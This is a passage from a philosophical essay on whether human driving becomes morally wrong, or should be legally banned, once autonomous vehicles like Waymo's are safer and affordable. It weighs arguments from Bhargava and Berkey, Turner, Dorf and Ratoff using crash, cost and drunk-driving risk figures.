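That claim depends heavily on the words "large populations". At the 2025 US death rate, a ten-mile drive carries about one chance in nine million of a death. Taking an AV that was 10% safer would lower that risk by about one chance in 90 million. Over a year of US driving, a 10% reduction would prevent nearly 3,700 deaths, some of them deaths of the drivers themselves. But the question is whether an individual driver acts wrongly, and she makes one trip at a time. Bhargava and Berkey rightly say that each person who switches lowers the risk for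 whoever she meets on the road, however many others switch, but this doesn't show how much she must be able to lower it before driving by hand is wrong. The next section discusses the objection that so small a risk violates nobody's rights.

Where Waymo operates, the gap is already far wider than 10%. The best measure for the safety condition is crashes that injure pedestrians, and Waymo reports that its cars have 93% fewer of these than average human drivers. If half of its miles carry no passenger, the reduction is still about 85% for each mile someone travels. A careful driver would injure fewer pedestrians than the average one, but she would have to be more than six times as safe as average to match Waymo's cars.

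### What drunk driving is supposed to prove

The equal-cost principle is hard to deny in simple cases. If two weedkillers work equally well and cost the same, but one drifts next door and makes the neighbours ill, a gardener should buy the other. Bhargava and Berkey also support the principle with the example of drunk driving, which is widely considered wrong because it endangers others.

Their explanation is that a drunk driver could get home in a way that endangers people less. Arranging a sober driver or waiting a few hours might be a bit of a nuisance, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. They draw on the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, who argued in 1985 that we may reasonably expect people to put up with great inconvenience to avoid killing others. To account for the nuisance, they strengthen the principle so that a person must use the safer means even if it is modestly more costly to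 her, where cost includes inconvenience and anything else that sets back her interests. This modest-cost principle implies the equal-cost one, since a person who must give up a little for others' safety must also act when she would give up nothing.

They conclude that driving yourself when an AV is available should be even easier to condemn than drunk driving, because an AV passenger doesn't have to find a sober friend or wait until morning, and can still travel door to door whenever she likes.

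The argument depends on the modest-cost principle being the best explanation of why drunk driving is wrong, and there are rival explanations. A reviewer of the paper suggested that drunk driving is wrong because the driver misuses the car, whereas a sober driver uses it as its makers intended. Bhargava and Berkey reply that needless danger is no more acceptable when it comes from proper use, which seems right.

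A threshold explanation of why drunk driving is wrong is harder to dismiss. On this view, people must accept a certain amount of danger from one another in order to live together. Only the drunk driver exceeds that amount, so the sober driver does nothing wrong by driving even when a safer machine is available. Bhargava and Berkey say their comparison doesn't require AVs to reduce risk by as much as sobriety does, but someone who believes in a threshold would deny this.

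Suppose a couple are driving to the coast, and he is 10% more likely than she is to hit someone. She is wide awake and doesn't mind driving the whole way. If a 10% difference counts as significant, the modest-cost principle implies that he does wrong by driving for an hour. Few people would agree, though they might well think it sensible for her to drive. If he were three times as likely to hit someone, many more would object to his driving. The case suggests that Bhargava and Berkey set the threshold for a significant difference too low for individuals, but it doesn't help to defend a driver whose risk to pedestrians is several times that of the AV.

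### Cars people already own, buses and big SUVs

One worry about the cost condition is that most people already own a car. Bhargava and Berkey reply that the condition compares what a trip costs a particular person by car with what it would cost her by AV, so it isn't enough for the two vehicles to sell at the same price. Someone with a working car may keep driving it for years if switching would cost her much more. They don't define a modest cost. Five dollars extra might be modest for a long road trip but too much for a run to the supermarket, and paying 25% more might be modest for a rich person but not for a poor one.

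Bhargava and Berkey add that drivers can't excuse themselves with a switching cost they wrongly created. Suppose one neighbour bought an ordinary car just before AVs became equally cheap for him, and another bought the same model just after. Both would now lose the same amount by switching, and both endanger the same pedestrians. Bhargava and Berkey hold that only the second does wrong each time he drives, because he should never have bought the car. We reason the same way about someone who drives to a remote bar, gets drunk and says he had no other way home. But this means that two people can make the same trips at the same risk, yet only one of them does wrong, because of when he bought his car years ago.

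Buses and trains already put less risk on others than cars do, so if people must use the safer means of travel, most driving might be wrong today. Bhargava and Berkey reply that "in many cases" fixed timetables, crowding, lack of privacy and longer journeys make public transport both less effective and more than modestly burdensome. This reply doesn't cover commuters who have a fast, frequent and uncrowded train.

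The reply also counts against AVs. If a timetable and a crowded seat are real burdens, so are waiting for a robotaxi, having nowhere to leave tools between stops and being unable to travel beyond the service area. The best alternative to driving can also change. Sparrow and Howard imagine automated minibuses that take people to and from railway stations, which would remove the part of a train journey that puts many people off. Waymo has taken a small step in that direction by giving money back to riders who use it after a public transport stop, as Dow reported in *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back when pairing a ride* (2026). If combining a train with a short automated ride endangered others less than an automated ride all the way, and was little extra trouble, the modest-cost principle would require taking the train.

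Large SUVs are a test case for the argument because they endanger people outside them more than small cars do, and people often drive them only because they like them. Bhargava and Berkey deny that their argument makes driving one wrong in general. Some people need the cargo space or tow trailers. An SUV also protects the people inside it, especially when many other vehicles are large, so switching to a small car would make them less safe. But Bhargava and Berkey do think it is wrong for someone who has both a Hummer and a smaller car, either of which would do, to drive the Hummer through streets with many pedestrians and almost no other vehicles just because they like it more.

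Bhargava and Berkey accept that their argument therefore condemns driving only if AVs are also safer for the people who ride in them. They expect this to hold even for an AV programmed to give its passengers no priority over strangers, because it would crash so much less. But saying that drivers needn't give up their own protection is generous to SUV owners, since some of that protection comes from passing the danger to whoever they hit. Bhargava and Berkey note that this leaves poorer people, who can't afford large vehicles, at greater risk, and offer it as a separate reason why the state might restrict SUVs.

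### Driving for pleasure

Riding in an AV does not offer the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider losing that pleasure a modest loss, and point out that nobody would excuse a drunk driver because he enjoys drinking. He can drink on another evening, just as someone who enjoys driving can do so on private roads or a race track.

They accept that, by this reasoning, driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already, and they say current attitudes to driving don't take the risk to others seriously enough. This conclusion is surprising, since they grant that ordinary driving is acceptable. A reader who thinks a Sunday drive is innocent may take the conclusion as a reason to reject the modest-cost principle.

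The conclusion also fits poorly with another of Bhargava and Berkey's claims, that their principles never require anyone to give up an acceptable purpose, only to pursue it by safer means. They use this claim to deny that the argument is too demanding. But a woman who wants to drive along the coast on Sunday has no safer way to do that. To condemn her, they have to say either that her real purpose is enjoyment, which a race track or a walk might also supply, or that she must give up the drive because it matters too little. The first reply depends on how we describe what she wants, and the second requires her to give up a purpose.

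### Choosing less harmful alternatives

Turner (2025), a philosopher at Bentley University, argues in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* that continuing a harmful practice is wrong if there is an alternative that is affordable, accessible, less harmful and functionally equivalent, meaning roughly that it does what the original did for the person. He distinguishes practices that are wrong in themselves, such as torture for amusement, from those that become wrong when something better comes along, and he puts driving in the second group. Surgery without anaesthetic is also in that group, since surgeons who operated that way did no wrong until ether and chloroform became available in the 1840s.

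The principle gives a sufficient condition for wrongness, so a practice that passes the test may still be wrong for other reasons. The principle does not by itself justify a ban. Under the principle, people should choose the least harmful alternative that meets the conditions, which for a city resident with a short commute might be a bicycle or the subway.

Turner first suggests that an alternative is functionally equivalent if it serves the same essential function, but he admits that people will disagree about what is essential. In his example, a veggie burger with the same protein replaces a hamburger if the hamburger's function is nutrition, but may not if taste and texture are part of that function.

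Requiring full equivalence would also excuse too much. A meat-eater could ignore immense suffering on factory farms because the substitute tastes slightly different. Turner therefore proposes a sliding scale, on which the alternative can match less closely when the old practice does more harm and the alternative would remove more of it. He also limits the principle to cases where the original practice does significant harm and the alternative does significantly less. Without this threshold, perfect virtual-reality holidays could make ordinary tourism wrong, which strikes most people as absurd.

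Turner thinks driving easily passes the threshold. He cites about 1.35 million road deaths a year and calculates that a 10% cut would save around 135,000 lives, or 116,000 using the WHO's newer total. He suggests that an alternative to driving must at least match the safety of the average human driver in all driving conditions. Level 4 robotaxis can't meet this standard because they drive only in certain conditions.

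Turner's sliding scale could require more of drivers than Bhargava and Berkey do. Under the modest-cost principle, a person never has to accept more than a modest loss, however many people die on the roads. Under Turner's scale, the loss she must accept grows with the harm, so she might have to take an AV or a bus even if it were a rather poor substitute for driving.

How much lost function a driver must accept depends on whether we count only the harm she causes or the harm all drivers cause, and Turner doesn't settle this. He applies the principle to individuals as well as groups, but the death toll he cites is for all the world's drivers, while one US driver's lifetime share is about 0.0055 deaths. The worldwide toll would justify asking people to give up far more than one driver's share would. Turner says future work should find a way to measure significant harm and weigh it against lost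 function. Until someone does, his scale shows which way each consideration counts, but not where a given driver falls. He also expects society's idea of significant harm to shift as AVs become common. If it does, a person's driving could become wrong partly because other people had stopped driving.

Dakota Digital Academy's *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* asks whether a duty to use self-driving vehicles would imply an obligation to create them. Turner sketches a version of his principle that would, under which a harmful practice is wrong if a good alternative could realistically exist, even if none does yet. This is harsh on a rural driver whom no robotaxi company has chosen to serve, and makes more sense as a demand on companies and governments.

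### A replacement for driving, or for transport?

*Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* quotes a Waymo safety report that describes the company's goal as technology that can "take someone from A to B" and allows "passengers to stay passengers". This accurately describes what Waymo sells. Sparrow and Howard likewise say the benefits of motor travel are transport and convenience, and Bhargava and Berkey judge AVs by the purposes people generally have when they travel by car.

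If driving is only a way of getting somewhere, an automated ride can replace it and may improve on it, because the passenger can work or sleep. Turner mentions both benefits, and notes that the passenger loses the freedom of controlling the car. If that control is part of what driving is for, no AV is functionally equivalent to a car driven by hand, however safe and cheap it becomes. A later section examines what the control is worth, but the arguments here need a way to account for it while its value is still unknown.

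If we count only transport, we can too easily declare a substitute equivalent to driving. The same reasoning would let a nutrition drink replace dinner with friends. But if we count everything the person values, a man who loves driving fast at night after a few drinks could say that no substitute would do. Bhargava and Berkey avoid both mistakes by counting what the substitute leaves out as a loss to the driver. We can then accept that the coast road matters to the Sunday driver and still ask whether it matters enough to justify the danger to cyclists.

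But then they need to defend, person by person, their claim that the loss is modest, as they already do with money. For a commuter stuck in traffic, the loss is probably zero. For someone who has spent ten years restoring an old car, or who feels helpless when a machine is in control, it may not be modest. Their argument can therefore show that a great deal of driving would become wrong, but not that all of it would.

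### Two drivers

Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Carl, live in a city where Waymo's fares match its San Francisco average and its safety record matches its average across five cities. Ruth is retired and makes two return trips a week, about three miles each way. Her car has just broken down for good, and she is thinking of buying a new one. Carl cleans offices and starts at four in the morning, before the buses run. He drives three miles each way in an old car that he owns outright. Robotaxis are available for all their journeys, and neither of them carries anything bulky or enjoys driving.

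The average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $19.69 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), which used data from the price-tracking firm Obi. At that price, Ruth's 208 rides a year would cost about $4,100. Owning a new car and driving it 15,000 miles a year costs $12,863 on average, according to a 2026 study by the motoring organisation AAA, cited in NerdWallet's *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?* Ruth would drive only about 620 miles, which would reduce the cost to about $8,800 if fuel and maintenance cost about 28 cents a mile. That rate combines the 2026 fuel price with the maintenance figure in AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025). The car would also lose value more slowly, but she would probably have to pay for parking.

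Carl works 230 days a year, so he would need 460 rides, which would cost about $9,100 in total. Fuel and maintenance for the same 1,380 miles cost him about $400. If he got rid of the car, he would also save on insurance, which averages about $1,700 a year, but he would still be about $7,000 worse off.

| Condition | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Met | Met |
| Cost | Met: about $4,100 for rides, $8,800 for a new car | Not met: about $9,100 for rides, $400 to keep driving |
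| Effectiveness | Met | Met |
| Safety | Met | Met |
| Is driving wrong? | Yes | No, on this argument |

Carl would drive more than twice as far as Ruth, so if they drive equally well, he would put other people at more than twice the risk. Bhargava and Berkey would still accept that Ruth would do wrong by driving and Carl would not, though a pedestrian on Carl's route might disagree. They condemn danger that a person could avoid with little sacrifice.

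Small changes would alter either result. If Ruth could find a used car that cost far less than the rides, she would be free to buy it. When Carl's car wears out, a new one would cost him about $9,000 a year for the same short commute, roughly what the rides cost. Buying it would then be wrong unless he also needed it for other trips.

A cheaper robotaxi would not necessarily make Carl's duty begin sooner, because the same vehicle has to meet both the cost and safety conditions. Axios put Tesla's average San Francisco fare at $8.17, which would cut his bill to about $3,800, still more than nine times what he spends on fuel and maintenance. Tesla also has no public crash rate to show that its cars meet the safety condition.

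The modest-cost principle also applies to passengers who pay a human to drive them, though Bhargava and Berkey don't discuss this. The average Lyft ride in San Francisco cost $15.47, and a Waymo cost $4.22 more, or about 27%. That is close to the 25% that Bhargava and Berkey call modest for a wealthy person and possibly too much for someone much poorer. If their argument is right, a well-paid passenger who picks the Lyft to save four dollars does the same kind of wrong as Ruth would by driving herself.

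## Whether the added risk justifies a legal ban

A law against human driving would punish people for something most of their neighbours do every day. Its supporters therefore have to do more than show that driving becomes wrong once automated vehicles (AVs) are safe, cheap and easy to get. Some argue that a ban would save enough lives to justify itself, and others that people who insist on driving violate other people's rights. The philosopher William Ratoff rejected both arguments in 2022.

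### Counting lives

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (Justia Verdict, 2016), the law professor Michael Dorf asks whether people should still be allowed to drive once driverless cars dominate the roads. His case for a ban is that it would save many lives and prevent an even larger number of serious injuries. He expects the gain to be largest when every car is automated, because two automated cars about to collide can coordinate their movements, while an automated car facing a human driver can control only its own.

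Dorf acknowledges that a ban would burden people who enjoy driving, people who will want old cars the way others want vinyl records, and people who would be frightened in a car they don't control. He takes the fear seriously, noting that we let people who are afraid of flying go by road, although flying is safer. He still thinks that saving tens of thousands of lives a year "pretty clearly" outweighs these concerns.

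The margin may be narrower than Dorf suggests. Suppose AVs prevented 80% of US road deaths, roughly the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. That would save about 29,000 lives a year. With some 240 million licensed drivers, it would mean one death prevented each year for every 8,000 people who had to stop driving. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so the benefit would be roughly $1,600 a year per driver. Fewer injuries would add to that, and more expensive travel would reduce it. A bored commuter would lose much less than $1,600 a year by giving up driving, but someone who has spent years restoring a car might lose more. This estimate probably supports Dorf, but it assumes a death rate that no AV fleet has yet driven far enough to establish.

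If saving lives were enough to justify a ban on human driving, it would also justify a speed limit of 20 miles per hour on every road. Dorf acknowledges this difficulty, noting that American law lets people skydive and requires cars to be "safe enough" rather than as safe as the safest model on sale. He answers that the standard rises as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, yet nobody would now defend selling a car without them. He adds that tolerance for risk is greatest when people endanger only themselves, whereas much of the benefit of automated vehicles would go to people in other vehicles.

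The turn-signal example supports a milder rule than a ban on driving. Regulators required signals on new cars, but many US states still let owners of antique cars signal by hand. Dorf also asks whether AVs would have to be ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer to justify a ban, but does not choose a number.

### The comparison with compulsory vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey want the state to ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. They oppose an immediate ban on driving because many people could not afford to switch at once. They defend the sales ban by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. They argue that anyone who accepts compulsory vaccination has similar reasons to accept the sales ban, and that the usual objections to compulsory vaccination have less force against the sales ban. Their argument does not assume that compulsory vaccination is justified.

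Bhargava and Berkey say AVs are like vaccines, in that refusing one may harm others and the benefits are greatest when nearly everyone takes part. They cite a European Commission report with estimates that AVs would save 1,100 US lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On those figures, the first tenth of the fleet saves 1,100 lives a year, and each additional tenth between 50% and 90% saves an average of about 3,000.

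Those estimates predate any large driverless fleet, and the record since then suggests that most of the benefit can come before universal adoption. Waymo's cars are a small minority of the traffic in every city they serve, yet they already crash far less often than human drivers. This weakens the comparison with vaccination but strengthens the case against the individual driver. In a well-vaccinated town, one more unvaccinated person barely raises anyone else's risk, whereas a person who drives adds some risk on every trip, even if everyone around her rides in an AV.

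This difference matters most for libertarians, who oppose coercing people for the common good. In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that even they should accept compulsory vaccination. He relies on what he calls the clean hands principle, which forbids taking part in collectively imposing unjust harm or risk. In one of his examples, a firing squad of ten is about to shoot a child, and an eleventh person who joins in does wrong even though the child would die anyway.

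*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) objects that the example doesn't fit. Each shooter's bullet would be enough to kill the child, so a libertarian can condemn each shooter for his own act, but one unvaccinated person is not enough to cause an outbreak. The paper concludes that the clean hands principle can justify compulsion only when immunity is close to the level at which outbreaks begin. This objection doesn't apply to driving, because one driver is enough to kill a pedestrian. So if the risk from human driving is unjust, a libertarian who thinks the state may stop people from imposing unjust risks can accept a driving ban more easily than a vaccine mandate.

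Bhargava and Berkey also argue that objections to vaccine mandates apply poorly to a ban on selling human-driven cars. Some critics of mandates say the state shouldn't make people accept one kind of risk, such as a side effect, to avoid another. Bhargava and Berkey reply that an AV only reduces a risk travellers already run. That is mostly true, but an AV can fail in ways a person wouldn't, as when a routing error left a Waymo stopped on a freeway, and a driver who is better than the machine would be at greater risk inside it. Other critics say a compulsory injection violates a person's control over her own body, and Bhargava and Berkey are right that a sales ban does not.

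They don't claim that the ban would save as many lives as vaccination. They say that someone who supports a vaccine mandate because she believes it saves 100,000 lives a year would hardly drop her support on learning that the figure was 25,000. But an injection takes a minute and leaves people free to live as before, while a ban on driving would permanently end something they do and, in some cases, love.

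### Ratoff's argument from rights

Ratoff's argument against making AVs compulsory is short:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. A person who drives herself instead of using an AV violates nobody's rights.
3. So the state may not require people to use AVs.

He allows that she may have a moral duty to use the AV. His claim is that the state may not enforce it.

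The first premise is Mill's harm principle, with "harm" read as a violation of rights. Ratoff prefers this reading because a looser one would let the state ban too much. A man whose wife divorces him may suffer terribly, but the state shouldn't forbid divorce on that account, because she hasn't violated his rights. Critics object that this reading makes the principle redundant, since a theory of rights already settles what the state may do. Ratoff answers that this doesn't matter here, because everyone who accepts the principle must oppose laws against conduct that violates no rights. He is correct, but his argument then depends on which rights people have against drivers.

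Ratoff defends the premise itself by asking us to imagine that the state could make the world much better by confiscating 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's property. He says it still shouldn't, because rights override the general good. He adds that if the general good could justify coercion, the state might imprison people who had survived a suicide attempt, for their own safety. Neither example shows that the harm principle is true. Someone can oppose taking nearly all of a man's property and still accept income tax or a quarantine. She can also think the state may act against danger to others, whether or not anyone's rights are at stake, without thinking it may punish people for their own good. Ratoff's premise also fits badly with ordinary traffic law, which requires a skilled driver to have a licence even though she doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights by driving without one.

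Ratoff begins his defence of the second premise by asking which right she could be violating. The best candidate comes from Sparrow and Howard, whom he reads as saying that people have a right not to face unnecessary risks. He agrees that something like this right exists, because it explains why drunk driving is wrong and why the law may require indicator lights. He calls a risk unnecessary when another activity has the same benefits without it, and he concedes that driving yourself is unnecessarily risky once AVs are available.

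He then points out that people impose unnecessary risks all the time. When he runs on the pavement instead of the treadmill in his garage, he slightly raises the chance of knocking somebody over, but nobody thinks he wrongs the neighbours. So the right must protect people only from unnecessary risks above some threshold of significance.

To show that driving falls below the threshold, Ratoff compares it with driving for fun. Let X be the risk to others from driving a certain distance, and Y the smaller risk from covering the same distance in an AV. Someone who drives to work instead of taking an AV adds a risk of X − Y. Someone who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds all of X, because watching television endangers nobody. X − Y is less than X, so if the commute violates other people's rights, the pleasure drive must too. But he finds it obvious that the pleasure drive violates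 nobody's rights, and concludes that the commute doesn't either.

### Is a drive for fun a fair comparison?

The arithmetic is correct for trips of equal length, but it has an implication Ratoff doesn't state. X − Y can't exceed X, however safe AVs become. So if driving for fun violates no one's rights, driving yourself to work wouldn't either, even if AVs never crashed. Dorf asks how much safer AVs must be, and the answer would then be that no improvement is enough.

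Ratoff's own definition of an unnecessary risk creates a problem for his argument. By that definition, the risk of a drive along the coast is necessary, because its pleasure can't be had without the risk, and watching television is no substitute. A bored commuter who drives herself adds risk and gets nothing that an AV wouldn't give her. A person could therefore consistently excuse the drive and condemn the commute. Ratoff might reply that some commuters enjoy driving too. That would protect them, but not the commuters who would be just as happy in the back seat.

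His other premise, that the pleasure drive is innocent, rests on an intuition that Bhargava and Berkey don't share, since they think such drives are often wrong already. In support of the intuition, Ratoff says that the chance of killing or injuring anyone on a drive around the city is tiny, citing one death for every 1.08 million miles driven in the United States in 2014.

That figure is wrong, and the error weakens his own argument. He reports 32,675 deaths and 3,026 billion miles, or one death per 93 million miles. He seems to have misread a rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. If his figure were right, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have about a 1 in 90 chance each year of being in a fatal crash, which is not trivial. On the correct figure, the chance of being in a fatal crash on a ten-mile drive is about 1 in 9.3 million.

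By the same correct figure, the chance of a death in a year's driving of 12,000 miles is about 1 in 7,700. Some of those deaths would be the driver's own, so the danger to others is lower. Injuries are far more common. At the rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, a person who drove 12,000 miles a year on city streets would be in an injury crash about once every 22 years. Many of those crashes would be minor or someone else's fault, but a figure for deaths isn't enough to support Ratoff's remark that most people never harm anyone by driving.

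### Grenades and tiny risks

Whether a risk looks negligible depends partly on whether it is measured per trip or per year. Müller and Gogoll (2020), who want to ban human driving from regular traffic, use a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from one of Brennan's, to argue that the risk is not negligible and that people don't accept such risks without some form of compensation.

Suppose a man amuses himself once a year by throwing a grenade into a busy street, with a 1 in 7,700 chance that it explodes and kills someone. The police would stop him, and nobody would think they had overreacted. Most people would still want him stopped if he instead threw a much less reliable grenade 1,200 times a year, with a 1 in 9.3 million chance of killing someone each time, which matches the risk from 1,200 ten-mile drives. Part of this reaction is to the grenade, a frightening weapon, but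 much of it is to his endangering others for nothing that most people value. If so, a threshold based only on the size of the risk is the wrong test.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers an alternative, which Brennan uses to explain why ordinary driving is acceptable and planting a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding is not. As *Libertarianism and Collective Action* reports Hansson's theory, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Today most people are exposed to risk from other drivers but also benefit, because they travel by car or depend on people who do. Once everyone could travel as easily in AVs, AV users would gain almost nothing from the added danger of those who still drove. Supporters of a ban can therefore explain why the same driving could be fair to others now and unfair later, which they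 can't do with Ratoff's threshold.

The theory also has a drawback for them. A woman who never travels by car benefits much less from traffic than a motorist does, so the theory might imply that some driving is already wrong.

### How much worse is drunk driving?

Ratoff expects the objection that his argument would also legalise drunk driving. He replies that it should be fairly obvious that alcohol adds significantly more risk than driving yourself instead of using an AV. As evidence, he cites the 10,497 people who died in US crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers in 2016, 28% of all road deaths. But that total doesn't measure the risk of a single drunk trip. If total deaths are the right measure, AVs that prevented half of the other 27,000 or so would save more people than ending drunk driving would.

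The right comparison is between the risks each choice adds over the same distance. If a sober driver's risk is 1 for each type of crash, then by Waymo's figures the risk of riding in one of its cars is about 0.18 for injury crashes and 0.05 for serious ones. Driving instead adds about 0.82 for injury crashes and 0.95 for serious ones.

NHTSA's *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2015) compared drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with others whom researchers stopped at the same places and times of day a week later. Drivers with a blood-alcohol level of 0.05% were about twice as likely to crash as sober drivers, and those at 0.08% about four times as likely. An earlier NHTSA-funded study, in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale, found smaller increases, to about 1.4 and 2.7 times the risk for sober drivers.

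| Choice | Risk added (sober driver's risk = 1) |
|---|---|
| Driving sober instead of riding in an AV | 0.82 for injury crashes, 0.95 for serious ones |
| Driving at 0.05% instead of sober | 0.4 (earlier study) to 1 (Virginia Beach) |
| Driving at 0.08% instead of sober | 1.7 (earlier study) to 3 (Virginia Beach) |

Ratoff is right about a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit in most US states, where alcohol adds roughly two to four times as much risk as refusing an AV. At 0.05%, the limit in Utah and most European countries, refusing an AV adds about as much risk as alcohol, or more. He can't easily treat a 0.05% limit as protection against a significant unnecessary risk and also say that refusing an AV adds too little risk to be significant.

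These figures overstate the AV's advantage, because Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk drivers. Removing every alcohol-impaired crash would lower the human rate by at most about 28%. The risk of riding in an AV would then be about 0.25 of a sober driver's for injury crashes and 0.07 for serious ones, so driving adds 0.75 or 0.93 of that driver's risk. For a careful driver with half the average risk, and counting the AV's empty miles, driving adds only about 0.29 of the driver's own risk for injury crashes, but still 0.79 for serious ones. In serious crashes, which matter most here, a good sober driver still adds nearly as much risk by driving instead of taking an AV as the Virginia Beach study attributes to driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

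The evidence on deaths supports Ratoff more strongly. Zador and colleagues estimated in 2000 that drivers aged 35 and over with a blood alcohol level of about 0.09% were about 11 times as likely as sober ones to die in a single-vehicle crash. If a sober driver's risk is 1, driving sober instead of riding in an AV adds at most 1, however safe the AV is. But those deaths are the drivers' own, so they are an imperfect guide to the harm drunk drivers do to others.

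His example of speeding has the opposite problem. He contrasts 25 miles per hour with 150, but the law also forbids 33 in a 30 zone. According to the WHO's fact sheet on road injuries, every 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, so driving 10% faster would raise it by somewhat less than half. This estimate describes traffic as a whole and is only a rough guide to the risk from one car. Still, the law seems to prohibit speeding that adds less danger than choosing to drive instead of using an automated vehicle would.

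A deeper problem is that Ratoff's test implies that a short drunk drive violates nobody's rights. Ratoff measures the amount of unnecessary risk an activity imposes, and says that even an epic road trip across the country falls below the threshold for violating rights. If one unit is the risk of driving a mile sober, a sober drive of 2,800 miles for fun adds 2,800 units, while driving three miles home with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% adds about nine.

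He could avoid this problem by measuring the risk to each person the driver passes. Drunk driving would then rank as worse than the road trip, as it should, because the trip spreads its danger over a great many people while the drunk driver puts a higher risk on each of the few he meets. But if a sober driver passes a thousand people in ten miles, each faces about a 1 in 9 billion chance of death, and a driver at 0.08% raises it to about 1 in 2 billion. It would be strange if people had a right against the second risk and none against the first. Bhargava and Berkey argue, more plausibly, that the difference is that the drunk driver could have avoided the danger with little burden to himself. In a city with good, cheap AVs, that would be true of many sober drivers too.

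This also explains the case of Ratoff's jogger. Running outdoors gives him something a treadmill doesn't, and the danger to others is very slight, so it would be unreasonable to ask him to run in his garage instead.

### One driver or all of them

Ratoff asks what a single driver does to other people, but a legislator chooses a rule for every driver, and a pedestrian faces the danger from all of them. Dorf weighs that danger by adding up lives, but contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, can weigh it without doing so. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a million people's headaches can never outweigh one person's death. This should appeal to Ratoff, who also refuses to sacrifice individuals for a greater total benefit.

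Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the dispute with aircraft that occasionally drop debris on people who never fly. On the ex ante view, the strength of each person's objection is the harm multiplied by its probability, so people on the ground can't reasonably reject air travel. On the ex post view, we know somebody will be hit and should count that person's injury in full, so air travel would have to stop. Most philosophers think this conclusion is too strict.

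The ex ante view seems to suit Ratoff, but it is less favourable to drivers than his argument about single trips. In 2025 about 1 in 9,300 Americans died on the roads. If AVs prevented 80% of those deaths, each person's risk would fall by about 1 in 12,000 a year, or about 1 in 145 over eighty years. If a typical victim loses forty years, each person would gain roughly 100 days of life on average. Some of that gain would come from protecting people from their own driving, so the gain from protecting them from others is smaller.

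The calculation suggests why a ban might be justifiable to some people and not to others. A woman who doesn't drive would gain the extra days without giving anything up, and many commuters would accept the exchange. A man who loves driving might reasonably refuse, since he would permanently lose one of his main pleasures. Under contractualism, his objection can't be overridden merely because more people are on the other side. Contractualists would have to ask whether his loss is greater than the largest loss any one person on the other side faces. A ban that let him drive on a few quiet roads or a track would be much harder to reject.

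Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives a reason to doubt that deaths should count for less when nobody knows who will die. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot one hostage dead or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but leave them permanently disfigured. If you can see who is in the thin box, under contractualism you should save her. Suppose instead that the boxes are painted, so nobody knows which hostage is in the thin one. Rüger sets full health at 10, disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures the others, so under the ex ante view you should let him kill. Rüger can't see why hiding the hostage's identity should change the right choice.

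As with the hostages in painted boxes, nobody knows which pedestrians human drivers will kill next year, but some will almost certainly die. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable when at least one person is almost sure to suffer it. By that standard, a rule permitting everyone to drive causes foreseeable harm, even though no single trip is almost sure to harm anyone. Someone could therefore agree with Ratoff that one woman's drive to work wrongs nobody and still think the rule allowing it is unjustified.

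The case for a ban isn't simple on the ex post view, though, because AVs will also kill people, some of whom would have lived if humans had kept driving. Each of those victims has as strong an objection as anyone killed by a human driver. Scanlon lets the number of people break a tie between equally serious individual objections. That would favour AVs by a wide margin if they cut deaths as much as they cut injuries, but the number of lives saved would then decide the matter after all.

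Endörfer proposes that society may permit risky but useful activities if it compensates the people they injure. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. He argues that on the ex ante view, Jeb could claim only the value of his arm multiplied by the small chance of losing it, which seems callous. Jeb should instead receive compensation for the injury he actually suffers.

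This offers a middle course between banning human driving and leaving things as they are. People could keep driving as long as anyone they injured was fully compensated. Money can do a good deal for a cyclist with a broken leg, but it can't help one who has died. Endörfer also quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who would permit commercial flights only if airlines met standards of due care as well as compensating people like Jeb. If due care on the road came to require using an automated vehicle whenever one was available at little extra cost, anyone who chose to drive instead would fail that standard before anyone was hurt.

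## Restricting drivers for their own good

Many of the people a ban on human driving would save are the drivers themselves. Someone who rejects paternalism can't count those lives in favour of a ban, because they think competent adults may decide what risks to take with their own lives. Dorf, in Justia Verdict, grants that libertarians can coherently oppose seat-belt and helmet laws, but he thinks the case for a driving ban is stronger because automated vehicles (AVs) would also protect other people. Official records of road deaths can be used to estimate how much of the benefit would go to other people.

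### Whose deaths count

The latest full breakdown by type of victim is for 2024, when 39,254 people died on US roads. The figures below combine NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) with its database of fatal crashes.

| Who died | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of cars, SUVs, vans and pickups | 17,268 | 44% |
| Passengers in those vehicles | 5,445 | 14% |
| Motorcycle riders | 5,950 | 15% |
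| Motorcycle passengers | 278 | 1% |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 18% |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 3% |
| Other people outside vehicles | 370 | 1% |
| People in large trucks, buses and other vehicles | 1,760 | 4% |

All drivers and motorcycle riders together made up 24,636 of the dead, or 63%. An anti-paternalist shouldn't exclude them all when counting third-party deaths, since many died because of someone else's driving. A driver killed when a pickup crosses into her lane is as much a third party as a pedestrian.

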